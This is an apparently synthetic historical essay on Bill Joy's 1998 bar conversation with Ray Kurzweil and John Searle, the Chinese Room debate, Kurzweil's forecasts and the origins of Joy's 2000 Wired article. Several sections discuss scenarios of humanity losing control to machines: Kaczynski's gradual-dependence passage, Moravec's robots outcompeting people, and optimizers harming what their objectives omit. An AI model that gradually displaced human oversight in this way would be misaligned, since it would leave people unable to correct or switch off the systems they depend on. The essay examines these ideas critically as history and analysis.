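# Bill Joy's meeting with Ray Kurzweil at the 1998 Telecosm conference

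## The September 1998 conference and the conversation in the hotel bar

In September 1998 the computer designer Bill Joy met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe. Both had come to speak at Telecosm, the writer George Gilder's annual technology conference. The philosopher John Searle, who was sitting with Joy, resumed an argument with Kurzweil about whether machines could be conscious. Kurzweil also gave Joy part of his forthcoming book. In April 2000, in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) were threatening to make human beings an endangered species. He wrote that his unease began the day he met Kurzweil.

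Most of what is known about the conversation comes from the opening paragraphs of that article. Kurzweil later recalled the conversation in public at least twice, in a few sentences each time.

### Telecosm and its host

Gilder came to technology late and by an odd route. Hafner (2003), in *The Revolution Is Coming, Eventually*, a *New York Times* profile, described how he wrote speeches for Richard Nixon and Nelson Rockefeller, then magazine articles against feminism, and then *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a best-selling defence of capitalism as a form of altruism. DePauw University introduced him as the living author President Reagan quoted most often. He then took time off to learn solid-state physics and became one of the semiconductor industry's leading pundits. He coined the word "telecosm" for the convergence of computers and communications. At the height of the Internet boom in early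 2000, his newsletters had 110,000 subscribers and his company ran half a dozen conferences a year.

The 1998 Tahoe meeting was the second Telecosm. Wood (2004), in *SDSC Director Fran Berman To Speak At 8th Annual Gilder/Forbes Telecosm Conference*, counted the 2004 event as the eighth annual conference, which puts the first in 1997. In August 1997 Watson (1997), in *The Telecosm's Last Dream*, ran a hostile guest editorial about that first conference by Mark Stahlman, a co-founder of the New York New Media Association. Stahlman wrote that it would take place in Palm Springs from 14 to 16 September, by invitation only, at a price of $3,800. He also quoted Gilder's advance description of his keynote, which complained of a "Luddite left" furiously opposed to the new networks.

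The audience in 1998 was probably made up of people who could pay several thousand dollars to hear that the Internet would make the world rich. Their host, George Gilder, used "Luddite" as an insult. Joy was an unlikely person to leave such a gathering frightened, and he knew how it would look. In his *Wired* article, he wrote that he trusted it was clear he was not a Luddite. Gilder was not reassured, and in 2001 he and Richard Vigilante attacked the article in print.

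### Joy, Kurzweil and Searle

Joy, then 43, had spent his career working on software and microprocessors. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote software for small computers, including the text editor vi, and the collection grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate. In 1982 he joined the founders of Sun Microsystems, a maker of workstations, and he was its chief scientist when he wrote the *Wired* article. At Sun he helped design three microprocessor architectures and create the programming language Java.

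Kurzweil had built the first reading machine for the blind, which scans a printed page and reads it aloud. In a debate reproduced in KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced him and also mentioned his music synthesizers and his National Medal of Technology, which he received after the Tahoe meeting. Kurzweil also wrote books of forecasts. The first, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, appeared in 1990, and the second, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, was due within months of the conference.

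Searle taught philosophy at Berkeley and wrote about mind and consciousness. In *John Searle*, Almond (2009) introduced him as a critic of the idea that artificial intelligence research will lead to conscious machines. Almond singled out Searle's Chinese Room argument, a thought experiment meant to show that following a program is not enough for understanding.

### Moore's law and strong AI

Kurzweil and Searle argued about both how fast computers would improve and whether a sufficiently advanced computer would be conscious.

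Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and roughly the chip's computing power, doubles every 18 to 24 months. The difference between 18 and 24 months becomes large over a few decades. If power doubles every *d* years, after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d*. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months increases power about a million times (20 doublings), while doubling every 24 months increases it about 33,000 times (15 doublings). Joy was in effect using the faster rate when he wrote in 2000 that machines of 2030 would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day.

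Kurzweil predicted even faster growth. In a November 2000 talk (Kurzweil 2001, *The 21st Century*), he said that transistor counts double about every 24 months, but that computing power quadruples in that time because smaller transistors also switch twice as fast. At that rate, computing power doubles every year and grows by a factor of about a billion over thirty years. He thought even this estimate was too low because he believed the rate of doubling was itself increasing.

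Strong AI is the view that a suitably built or programmed computer would have a mind and be conscious, not merely behave as if it did. Searle named the view in 1980 in order to argue against it. Someone can reject strong AI and still expect computers to outperform people at every task, because the disagreement is over whether such a machine would have subjective experience. Kurzweil used the phrase "spiritual machines" to mean future machines that convincingly claim to be conscious, which leaves open whether the claim would be true.

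### The day at Lake Tahoe

Kurzweil gave a talk, then appeared with Searle on the closing panel, "Spiritual Machines". The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, said in a 2021 post, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, that he had moderated the discussion and wrote a paper for the magazine *First Things* in response. Dembski was probably there partly because of Gilder's other affiliations. Calvin University's *George Gilder* lists Gilder as a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute in Seattle, where Dembski has also been a fellow. Joy named Kurzweil and Searle as panellists and Dembski named himself as moderator, but neither mentioned anyone else on the platform.

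The panel led to a 2002 anthology, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong A.I.*, which Jay Richards helped edit. The notes to *Jay Richards at COSM Talks Kurzweil and Strong AI*, a 2019 interview on the podcast ID the Future, mistakenly trace the book to the first Telecosm, held a year before the panel.

Joy had his own session that day or earlier in the conference, but its subject is unknown. A few weeks later he was on stage promoting Jini, Sun's new system for letting devices find and use one another over a network. MCPmag's *Suns Gage Hypes the Distributed World* (1998) reports that he told developers "the future is distributed". He may have said much the same at Tahoe, but that is a guess based on the timing.

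After Joy's and Kurzweil's sessions were over, Joy was talking with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came up to them. Joy listened as Kurzweil and Searle resumed their discussion from the panel. By his own account, he had missed both the panel and Kurzweil's talk, though retellings often put him in the audience for a debate between the two men.

Joy missed Kurzweil's talk, so he did not see the charts Kurzweil relied on in his talks in those years, dozens of them, covering everything from census machines to the cost of sequencing DNA. He also missed any objections the panel raised, so Dembski's paper and the 2002 anthology are poor guides to what he heard and found alarming. Joy described the bar conversation in a single sentence. Kurzweil was saying that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with robots "or something like that",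 and Searle was answering that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. The words "or something like that" are Joy's own. He was paraphrasing from memory more than a year later.

In the bar, Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy became more uneasy when he read it afterwards, especially at a passage about a society that has come to depend on its machines.

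### Why Joy listened

Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction. He already believed that genetic engineering and nanotechnology were giving people the power to remake the world, but the idea that intelligent robots were realistic and near was new to him. He wrote that he took it seriously because of Kurzweil's "proven ability to imagine and create the future".

Kurzweil's record is a better reason to take his predictions seriously than it may sound. He specialized in pattern recognition, the branch of computing that deals with printed letters, speech and images, and his reading machine had made it work in a product people could use. Someone with that history knows how much harder it is to build a working device than a demonstration. He also claimed that while writing his first book in the late 1980s, he had foreseen the Internet's rapid growth in the mid-1990s. This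 record is relevant to how soon a machine might do something, but much less so to whether the machine would be conscious, which was the point Searle was pressing. Joy did not record any answer to Searle.

Another reason Kurzweil's standing would have counted for so much in that conversation is that his forecast went beyond what Joy then expected of chips. Later in the article, Joy wrote that until 1999 he had believed Moore's law might hold only until about 2010, when chips would begin to reach physical limits. In the autumn of 1998, then, he still expected perhaps twelve more years of it. At 18 months per doubling, that is eight doublings, a factor of 256, with no obvious successor technology. A chip designer who expected a slowdown after that had decent professional grounds for treating thinking robots as fiction. Kurzweil was telling him that the growth would continue. Joy's own estimate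 did not change until the following year, when progress in molecular electronics persuaded him. His dates therefore suggest that he was largely taking Kurzweil's forecast on trust at the conference, though he did not say so himself.

### How well the accounts agree

Kurzweil confirmed the core of the story within months of the article. In his November 2000 talk, he said that three nanotechnology researchers, Robert Freitas, J. Storrs Hall and Ralph Merkle, had teased him about his conversation with Joy "in a bar in Lake Tahoe". He supposed that the conversation had started Joy on the course he was still on, and added that Searle had been there. However, Kurzweil had surely read Joy's version by then and could have relied on it.

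Kurzweil's second recollection is less precise. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a panel discussion in *Partisan Review*, the moderator Edward Rothstein asked whether some lines of research should stop because of their dangers. Kurzweil replied that he had been part of a dialogue about this that began in a bar at Lake Tahoe three and a half years earlier. He said he had written more about the dangers of technology in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* because critics had faulted his first book for neglecting them, and that Joy had picked up on those darker scenarios. The *Wired* article, he said, followed "about eight months later".

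Kurzweil's figure of eight months cannot be right. The article appeared in April 2000, about nineteen months after the September 1998 conference and about fifteen after the book's publication in early 1999. He gave the figure in a spoken answer that also credited Joy with inventing Java, though Joy claimed only to have taken part in its creation. Repeating the figure makes the article look like a quick reaction to an alarming conversation in a bar. Joy described a slower process in which he read further, shared the troubling passages with friends to see how they reacted, and flew to Los Angeles to discuss them with the computer designer Danny Hillis.

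Dembski's post discusses the conference but not the conversation in the bar. He placed the event at Lake Tahoe in the fall of 1998 and remembered that the baseball players Mark McGwire and Sammy Sosa were competing for the home-run lead at the time. Their race lasted until the regular season ended in the last days of September, so the memory fits the date. People seldom invent such incidental details, but he was writing 23 years after the event.

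Joy is the only one of these witnesses to report the other details: that the meeting was accidental, that he had missed the talk and the panel, that he was already sitting with Searle when Kurzweil walked up, and that Kurzweil gave him the preprint in the bar. Kurzweil's remark that Joy picked up on the book's darker scenarios is consistent with Joy getting the preprint there, but does not confirm it. None of these details is implausible, and Kurzweil had the opportunity to correct the published version but let it stand. Joy's claim that his unease began that day needs more caution, because people looking back on a long train of thought tend to give it a cleaner starting point than it had. He opened the same paragraph by saying that the ethics of new technologies had concerned him from the moment he became involved in making them.

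Kurzweil had expected the conversation to lead to a different dispute. He told an audience in November 2000 that he had thought some of his exchanges with Searle would be more controversial, but that fewer people turned out to be interested in consciousness.

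## What Kurzweil and Searle disagreed about

No transcript of the "Spiritual Machines" panel has surfaced, so the best evidence of the two men's disagreement is what they published over the next eight months. Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book in "I Married a Computer", in the 8 April 1999 issue of The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil sent an angry letter, which the magazine printed on 20 May with Searle's answer. They may have put things differently at Lake Tahoe, but Kurzweil had already written the book by then, and Searle had been making his central argument since 1980.

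### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil began with hardware, where he expected chips to reach the physical limits of silicon around 2020, ending Moore's law. He did not think this mattered much, because he saw Moore's law as part of a longer trend, the law of accelerating returns, under which technological progress in general is at least exponential. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had each sustained the growth of computing before integrated circuits took over. He counted about 32 doublings since the first computers of the 1940s, or roughly one every 20 months. He attributed this growth to engineers using each generation of machines to design the next, which also shortens the time between doublings. That may well describe the past, but it does not guarantee that a successor to silicon will be ready when silicon reaches its limits.

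He then estimated how much computing a brain does. He took 100 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 connections for each neuron, and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16

That is 20 million billion calculations per second. All three figures are round, and treating one signal at one connection as one calculation is a guess about what matters in a brain. But exponential growth limits how much an error in the estimate would delay the forecast. If the estimate were a thousand times too low, computers would need ten more doublings, which would take ten years or less at Kurzweil's rate.

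Kurzweil predicted that a $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) would match one human brain in 2019, and that $1,000 would buy the capacity of a thousand brains by 2029. These figures imply that computing power per dollar would grow 4,000-fold in ten years, doubling every ten months.

A fast computer would still need software. In his letter, Kurzweil complained that Searle had all but ignored the part of the book about where that software would come from, and he had a point. Kurzweil proposed to reverse engineer the brain by scanning it in microscopic detail, working out the method each region uses, and running those methods on faster hardware. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* listed his prediction that scanners would be able to capture an entire brain by 2020 to 2025. Understanding the scans would take longer. In the book's description of 2029, researchers have decoded many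 of the brain's specialized regions, but fewer than half.

From there, Kurzweil predicted the merger of people and machines that Joy heard about in the bar. Neural implants would first treat disabilities and then improve perception, memory and reasoning in healthy people. Machines would run on designs taken from human brains, and the distinction between people and machines would blur. Eventually a person could have their brain scanned and live on as a program. "We will be software, not hardware," Kurzweil wrote, and by 2099 he expected software-based humans to far outnumber those still using neurons.

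Kurzweil also predicted when machines would pass for people. He often referred to the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in 2019 there would be many reports of computers passing the test, but knowledgeable observers would reject them. By 2029, he thought, computers would pass versions that seemed valid, though some controversy would persist. Computers would also claim to be conscious, and most people would accept the claim.

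### Searle's objection

Searle granted, for the sake of argument, Kurzweil's predictions about hardware and what computers would do, but replied that these had no bearing on whether computers would understand anything or be conscious.

Searle's main argument was the Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions, and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, since a computer also handles symbols by rules that don't include their meanings. Searle concluded that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese,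 it can't make a computer understand it either.

The story supports a short argument. A program consists of syntax, rules for handling symbols according to their form. Understanding requires semantics, a grasp of what the symbols mean. Syntax by itself does not produce semantics, so no program is enough by itself for understanding.

In the review, Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to chess because Kurzweil had discussed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A man who had never heard of chess could follow a rule book, exchange meaningless symbols with people outside the room, and win games without knowing he was playing. Searle argued that the same was true of Deep Blue, whose symbols could as easily have stood for dance steps. It examined 200 million positions a second, scored the possible outcomes using some 8,000 factors, and selected the move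 with the highest score.

Searle's second charge was that Kurzweil confused simulating a thing with duplicating it. A perfect computer model of the stomach will not digest a pizza. He held that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, much as stomachs cause digestion, and that a model of those processes need not cause consciousness. He did not think neural networks avoided this problem, because an ordinary symbol-handling computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can. As for machines that claim to be conscious, he pointed out that he could already program his own computer to print "I am conscious".

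Joy remembered Searle saying that robots could not be conscious. In his review, Searle made a weaker claim. He denied that running the right program is enough to make a machine conscious, but he saw no objection in principle to an artificial brain with a different chemistry, so long as it duplicated the power of real brains to cause consciousness. He also admitted that he could not prove a computer was unconscious, any more than he could prove that his chair was. He may have spoken more loosely over a drink, or Joy may have shortened what he said.

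### The letters of May 1999

Kurzweil's most important reply was that understanding belongs to the whole system, not to the man in Searle's room, who is only the central processor. The system also includes the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. Kurzweil wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do."

The roboticist Hans Moravec sent the magazine the same objection. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999), he estimated that a person following the rules by hand might need 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. If the brain is as fast as Kurzweil estimated, a person doing one calculation per second would need about 630 million years to work through one second of brain activity.

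These numbers weaken the argument somewhat. The Chinese Room is persuasive because people picture a man with a book, who plainly does not understand Chinese, but intuition is a poor guide to a process that would take longer than most species survive. The reply also identifies a real gap in the reasoning. A whole can have properties that its parts lack, so the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that the man, the book and the notes together fail to understand it. But the reply gives no positive reason to believe that together they understand anything.

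Searle answered that the man does not understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer has no way either. This repeats the premise that syntax cannot produce semantics, which Kurzweil rejected. Searle did not use the better answer from his 1980 paper, in which the man memorizes the rule book and does all the work in his head. The man then contains the entire system but still does not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply have to say that his brain would be running a second mind that understands Chinese and that he knows nothing about. Some philosophers find that absurd, while others think it is simply what the story describes.

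Kurzweil was less convincing when he charged that Searle's argument was circular. Searle had written of the man in the chess room that "he is just a computer", and Kurzweil read this as assuming the conclusion. But as Searle replied, the man's ignorance of Chinese is a fact about him and does not depend on any view about computers. In "Locked in His Chinese Room", his response to Searle in the 2002 anthology, Kurzweil applied Searle's wording to the brain. He argued that neurons only adjust the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing on their own, so by Searle's reasoning people understand nothing. Searle's answer was that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he could not say what those powers were, and he admitted that neuroscientists had very little idea how the brain produces consciousness.

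On simulation, Kurzweil answered that he was proposing a third possibility, a "functionally equivalent re-creation". He said that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest pizza, and that implants already did the work of damaged tissue for some people with deafness or Parkinson's disease. Searle asked which function the copy should match. He said his pocket calculator is better than he is at producing answers to sums, but lacks the conscious thinking he does while working them out. He had also argued in the review that appealing to implants gives up the book's main idea, because if what matters is physical equipment with the right effects, then people are not simply software.

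Searle had the stronger argument about consciousness. Anyone can check whether an artificial stomach breaks down food, but there is no comparable check for consciousness, and Kurzweil conceded in the same letter that subjective experience cannot be measured objectively. Intelligence is different, because a simulated calculation gives the same answer as a real one. A program that simulates a strong chess player will beat most people at chess. Searle accepted this, and was willing to call a chess computer more intelligent than Kasparov if the word "intelligent" referred only to results.

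### Consciousness and danger

Joy feared what machines might do, and Searle had accepted all of Kurzweil's claims about what they would do, so Joy's fear did not depend on whether machines would be conscious. A robot that works more cheaply than a person can take that person's job, or eventually the land and energy that people live on, whether or not it feels anything. A government or a terrorist can misuse an unconscious machine as easily as a conscious one. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology, two of the three technologies that came to worry Joy, need not involve minds at all, since something without experiences, such as a virus, can kill millions of people.

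In Kurzweil's scenario, people realize by 2029 that civilization can no longer disengage from its dependence on machine intelligence. That would be equally true if the machines, like Searle's Chinese Room, understood nothing.

Searle's argument should have made Joy more worried about the merger of humans with machines. If running the right program is not enough to produce consciousness, then someone who has their brain scanned and discards the original may die, leaving behind software that behaves as though it were the same person. If everyone followed Kurzweil's plan, there could be no conscious people left.

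Searle later argued that whether machines are conscious affects whether they are dangerous. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy humanity. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) identifies Searle's central claim as being that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle concluded that there was no real danger of them rising up on their own.

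Searle anticipated the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion of the review, quotes his response. He said that behaviour is enough for flying aircraft or winning at chess, but that a person who fears a malicious superintelligence fears real malice, which requires consciousness. He allowed that a human being could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but denied that the machines would set out to do it themselves.

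This objection works against a machine that hates people, but Bostrom had not described such a machine. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from a research institute that shares Bostrom's concern, pointed out that he had explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Here, a system pursues a goal if it compares possible actions by their expected results and selects the ones that score best. Deep Blue did that without wanting to win. MIRI imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard whose life depends on beating a chess computer. That person would care how well the computer chooses its moves, even if it does not literally play chess.

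The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quoted, explained how a system can cause harm without ill will. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program that maximizes a factory's output, with no term in its objective for the river next door, will ruin the river if doing so raises output even slightly. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2012, when faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million.

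The lost money and the ruined river would be just as real even if, as Searle could reply, words like "goal" only describe how an observer interprets the machine. For his conclusion to follow, Searle must also assume that a machine without consciousness could never plan well enough to be dangerous. MIRI conceded that this might be true, but it is a claim about capability, and in 1999 Searle had been willing to grant all the capability Kurzweil asked for.

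### The forecast for 2029, seen from late 2026

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expected computers to reach human level by 2029. In conversation, machines seem, if anything, ahead of that date. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona, for the human 73% of the time, though Kurzweil had a much longer test in mind. As of December 2026, AI systems can also complete programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they have solved open problems in mathematics, which fits his forecast that machines would produce significant new knowledge. Developers trained these systems largely on human writing instead of copying scanned brains, as he had expected. His hardware prices were far too optimistic. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics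 card went on sale in 2025 at $1,999, a little over $1,000 in 1999 money, and by the company's figures it performs about 3.4 million billion low-precision operations per second. That is about a sixth of the capacity of one brain on Kurzweil's estimate, and he forecast the capacity of a thousand brains for that price by 2029. He also expected almost no human employment in production, farming or transport by then, which is nowhere near true. None of this settles whether any of the machines are conscious. A language model learns from text in which people describe their inner lives, so it can fluently claim to have one whether or not it does, and Searle's objection to his computer's printed "I am conscious" also applies to that claim.

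## From Kurzweil's preprint to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

### The passage on dependence

A passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge" troubled Joy more than any other part of Kurzweil's preprint. In its scenario, computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. The machines then do all the work, and either make their own decisions or remain under human control.

If the machines decide for themselves, nobody can predict the result. The passage describes people letting machines make one decision after another because the machines' decisions work out better, rather than a robot revolt or a deliberate handover. Eventually, the decisions that keep society running are too complicated for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

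If people keep control, a tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might keep people healthy and busy with hobbies, and treat the dissatisfied as patients. The passage compares these people to domestic animals.

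Readers of Kurzweil's book had to turn the page to learn that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One of them gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He was right to judge the reasoning separately from the crimes. The crimes are a good reason not to take Kaczynski's word, but readers can check each step of this argument for themselves. Joy did not share Kaczynski's goal of destroying industrial society.

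The weak point in Kaczynski's argument is the step from dependence to helplessness. Airlines depended on the Boeing 737 MAX, yet regulators grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. They could do so because people outside Boeing understood enough about its faults and air travel could continue without the plane. Kaczynski's scenario has neither safeguard, but he did not show that people would lose both. Joy read the passage as describing unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria produced by the overuse of antibiotics, and thought such surprises were normal in complex systems.

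### Moravec, Hillis and a plague novel

Joy began handing the book to friends and watching them discover who had written the passage. Around the same time he found *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which supported Kaczynski's fears, although Moravec was content for robots to succeed humanity. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which, he wrote, died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

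The biological argument is weaker than the economic one, because about a hundred species of opossum still live in South and Central America, and one has spread north as far as Canada. The economic argument requires only that robots outproduce people and that no law reserves resources for people.

Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, and Hillis's wife, Pati. Hillis told him that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. He was probably right, but this should not have reassured anyone who had just read Kaczynski, who described gradual change as the way people lose control. Kurzweil's book also quoted Hillis as saying that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

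Joy remembered *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel he had read almost twenty years earlier, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing an engineered disease. He noted that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician.

### Nanotechnology, abandoned and revived

Joy had been interested in dangerous technology for more than ten years when he met Kurzweil. In the mid-1980s he had read *Engines of Creation*, in which the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. The book mostly calmed Joy, who saw less reason to stay up all night solving problems if abundance was coming anyway. He liked to give people the homework assignment of using nanotechnology to create a vampire, with extra credit for an antidote.

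Joy spoke at the first conference on nanotechnology in October 1989. The programme, preserved in the Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, lists his talk as "What could we do with a trillion processors?" According to the institute's retrospective *1989*, he admitted he had trouble envisioning an answer. By his own later account, he also told the audience, "We can't simply do our science and not worry about these ethical issues." Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, discussed at the same conference how to control self-replicating systems, which Joy made the central danger in his article a decade later.

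Joy dropped the subject of nanotechnology because physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. He moved to Colorado and began working on the software that became Java and Jini. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy reread Drexler and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of the long section on dangers.

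Joy got the idea of the robots from Kurzweil, but Hasslacher brought him back to nanotechnology, and the idea of the plague came from a novel. Joy's statement that his unease began at Lake Tahoe fairly describes when he became anxious, but it overstates the meeting's role in the history of his ideas.

Hasslacher had some basis for his news. In July 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Molecular Computer Takes a Major Stride* reported that chemists at UCLA and Hewlett-Packard had made simple logic gates from rotaxanes, molecules shaped like a barbell with a ring around it. Their leader, James Heath, hoped to fit the power of 100 workstations into a grain of sand in about a decade. But Hasslacher soon had a commercial interest in the field. Markoff (2000), in *Molecular Structure Used in Circuit System*, reported that Hasslacher and the engineer Mark Reed, whom Joy also credited with teaching him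 about the field, were founders of Molecular Electronics Corp., incorporated in December 1999. The company had no working prototype and promised one within 18 to 24 months. Joy's article mentioned both men but not the company. MIT Technology Review's *nano hype* was more guarded and called for "tough-minded skepticism" about molecular computing.

### A million times by 2030

Hasslacher's news also mattered for robots, because it removed Joy's main reason for expecting computers to stop improving. Joy forecast that computing power would grow a million-fold from 2000 to 2030, which required 20 doublings, one every 18 months. If the doublings had ended around 2010, as he had expected until 1999, power would have grown only about 100-fold. The remaining factor of 10,000 depended on molecular electronics or some other replacement for silicon.

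Joy called a million-fold increase in computing power "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". A personal computer in 2000 ran at about a billion cycles per second, so a machine a million times as powerful would perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. That is ten times Moravec's estimate of what it takes to match a brain, but a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Reaching Kurzweil's figure would take another six or seven years of doubling.

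Joy was also bolder about intelligence in the article than he had been a few months before. On 2 October 1999 he gave a short talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, printed as Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. It already contained the million-fold forecast, for 2029, and the worry about small groups with powerful technologies. But he said only that people might create artificial intelligences beyond their own "within the next century", whereas in *Wired* he wrote that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030. In the talk he also asked for a discussion but did not propose giving anything up.

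### The argument for relinquishment

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR and contrasted them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and gas programmes tended to need large operations. He thought knowledge alone would be enough to use GNR, without large facilities or rare materials, so individuals or small groups could cause disasters that once only a state could have caused. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In an interview with Casey Walker for *Wild Duck Review* (Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*), he said that biologists still needed laboratory experiments, but that the barrier to entry would fall, and finally vanish, as their work moved onto computers.

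Self-replication made this worse than earlier weapons, because an organism or device that copies itself can spread from a single release, while a bomb explodes only once. Drexler had illustrated the growth with a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours, one replicator would have doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion (2^36). Drexler added that the growth stops when the raw materials run out, so the damage depends on what the replicator can consume. Joy feared "gray goo", replicators that could live on the natural world and reduce it to dust. He thought a simple laboratory accident might start it.

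Joy did not expect anyone to stop voluntarily. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR for profit and in competition with each other, and each advance would look sensible by itself. He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw. The article had a different emphasis, warning of the "empowerment of extreme individuals". An unforeseen business disaster is a harder problem because nobody involved would mean any harm.

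Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy argued that it could develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere itself. He had similar objections to shields against genetic engineering and robotics, and thought they would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. He also rejected moving into space, because most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow those who left.

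Having ruled out the alternatives, Joy settled on relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His case against shields is the least developed part of this argument. He gave a reason to fear Drexler's shield but hardly any reason to fear the others. Vaccines and air filters defend against engineered diseases, and both are far less dangerous than a plague. Joy also told Walker that a defence must stop every virus while an attacker needs only one to get through, but a defence that sometimes fails can still save most of the people it protects. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment.

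### Two estimates of extinction

To show how serious the danger was, Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 percent. Joy also quoted Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Both figures are estimates, and they describe different things. In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie estimated the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries, a time frame Joy left out. If the risk is spread evenly, 30 percent over five centuries comes to about 7 percent per century. Leslie also counted every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and natural disasters, so his figure is of little use for judging the risk from GNR alone. Kurzweil said only that the chance of survival was better than even, which is consistent with any risk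 below 50 percent.

Joy adds in his notes that Leslie's estimate rises substantially for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated. Suppose the number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that about 100 billion have been born so far. If a person is equally likely to be any human who ever lives, being about the 100 billionth is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total. Someone who reasons this way and starts by giving the smaller total a 1 percent chance should raise that to about 91 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their place in history as a random draw, and Joy called the argument controversial in his October talk.

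Joy's argument did not depend on any of these numbers. By his account, the physicists at Los Alamos had worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead when a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Even a 1 percent risk of extinction from GNR would be more than 3,000 times as large.

### Treaties and inspections

Joy's model was the American decision, announced by President Nixon in 1969, to give up biological weapons unilaterally, along with the 1972 and 1993 conventions that banned biological and chemical weapons. He explained the decision as self-interest. Biological weapons are hard to invent but easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy, so a country that develops them helps arm its enemies. The same reasoning applies to GNR and does not require rivals to trust each other.

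Joy admitted that verification would be harder than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests and radioactivity, and could distinguish military from commercial work reasonably well. With genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the same company might do both in the same building. Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as at physical sites, with new legal protection for trade secrets so companies could open their work to scrutiny. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

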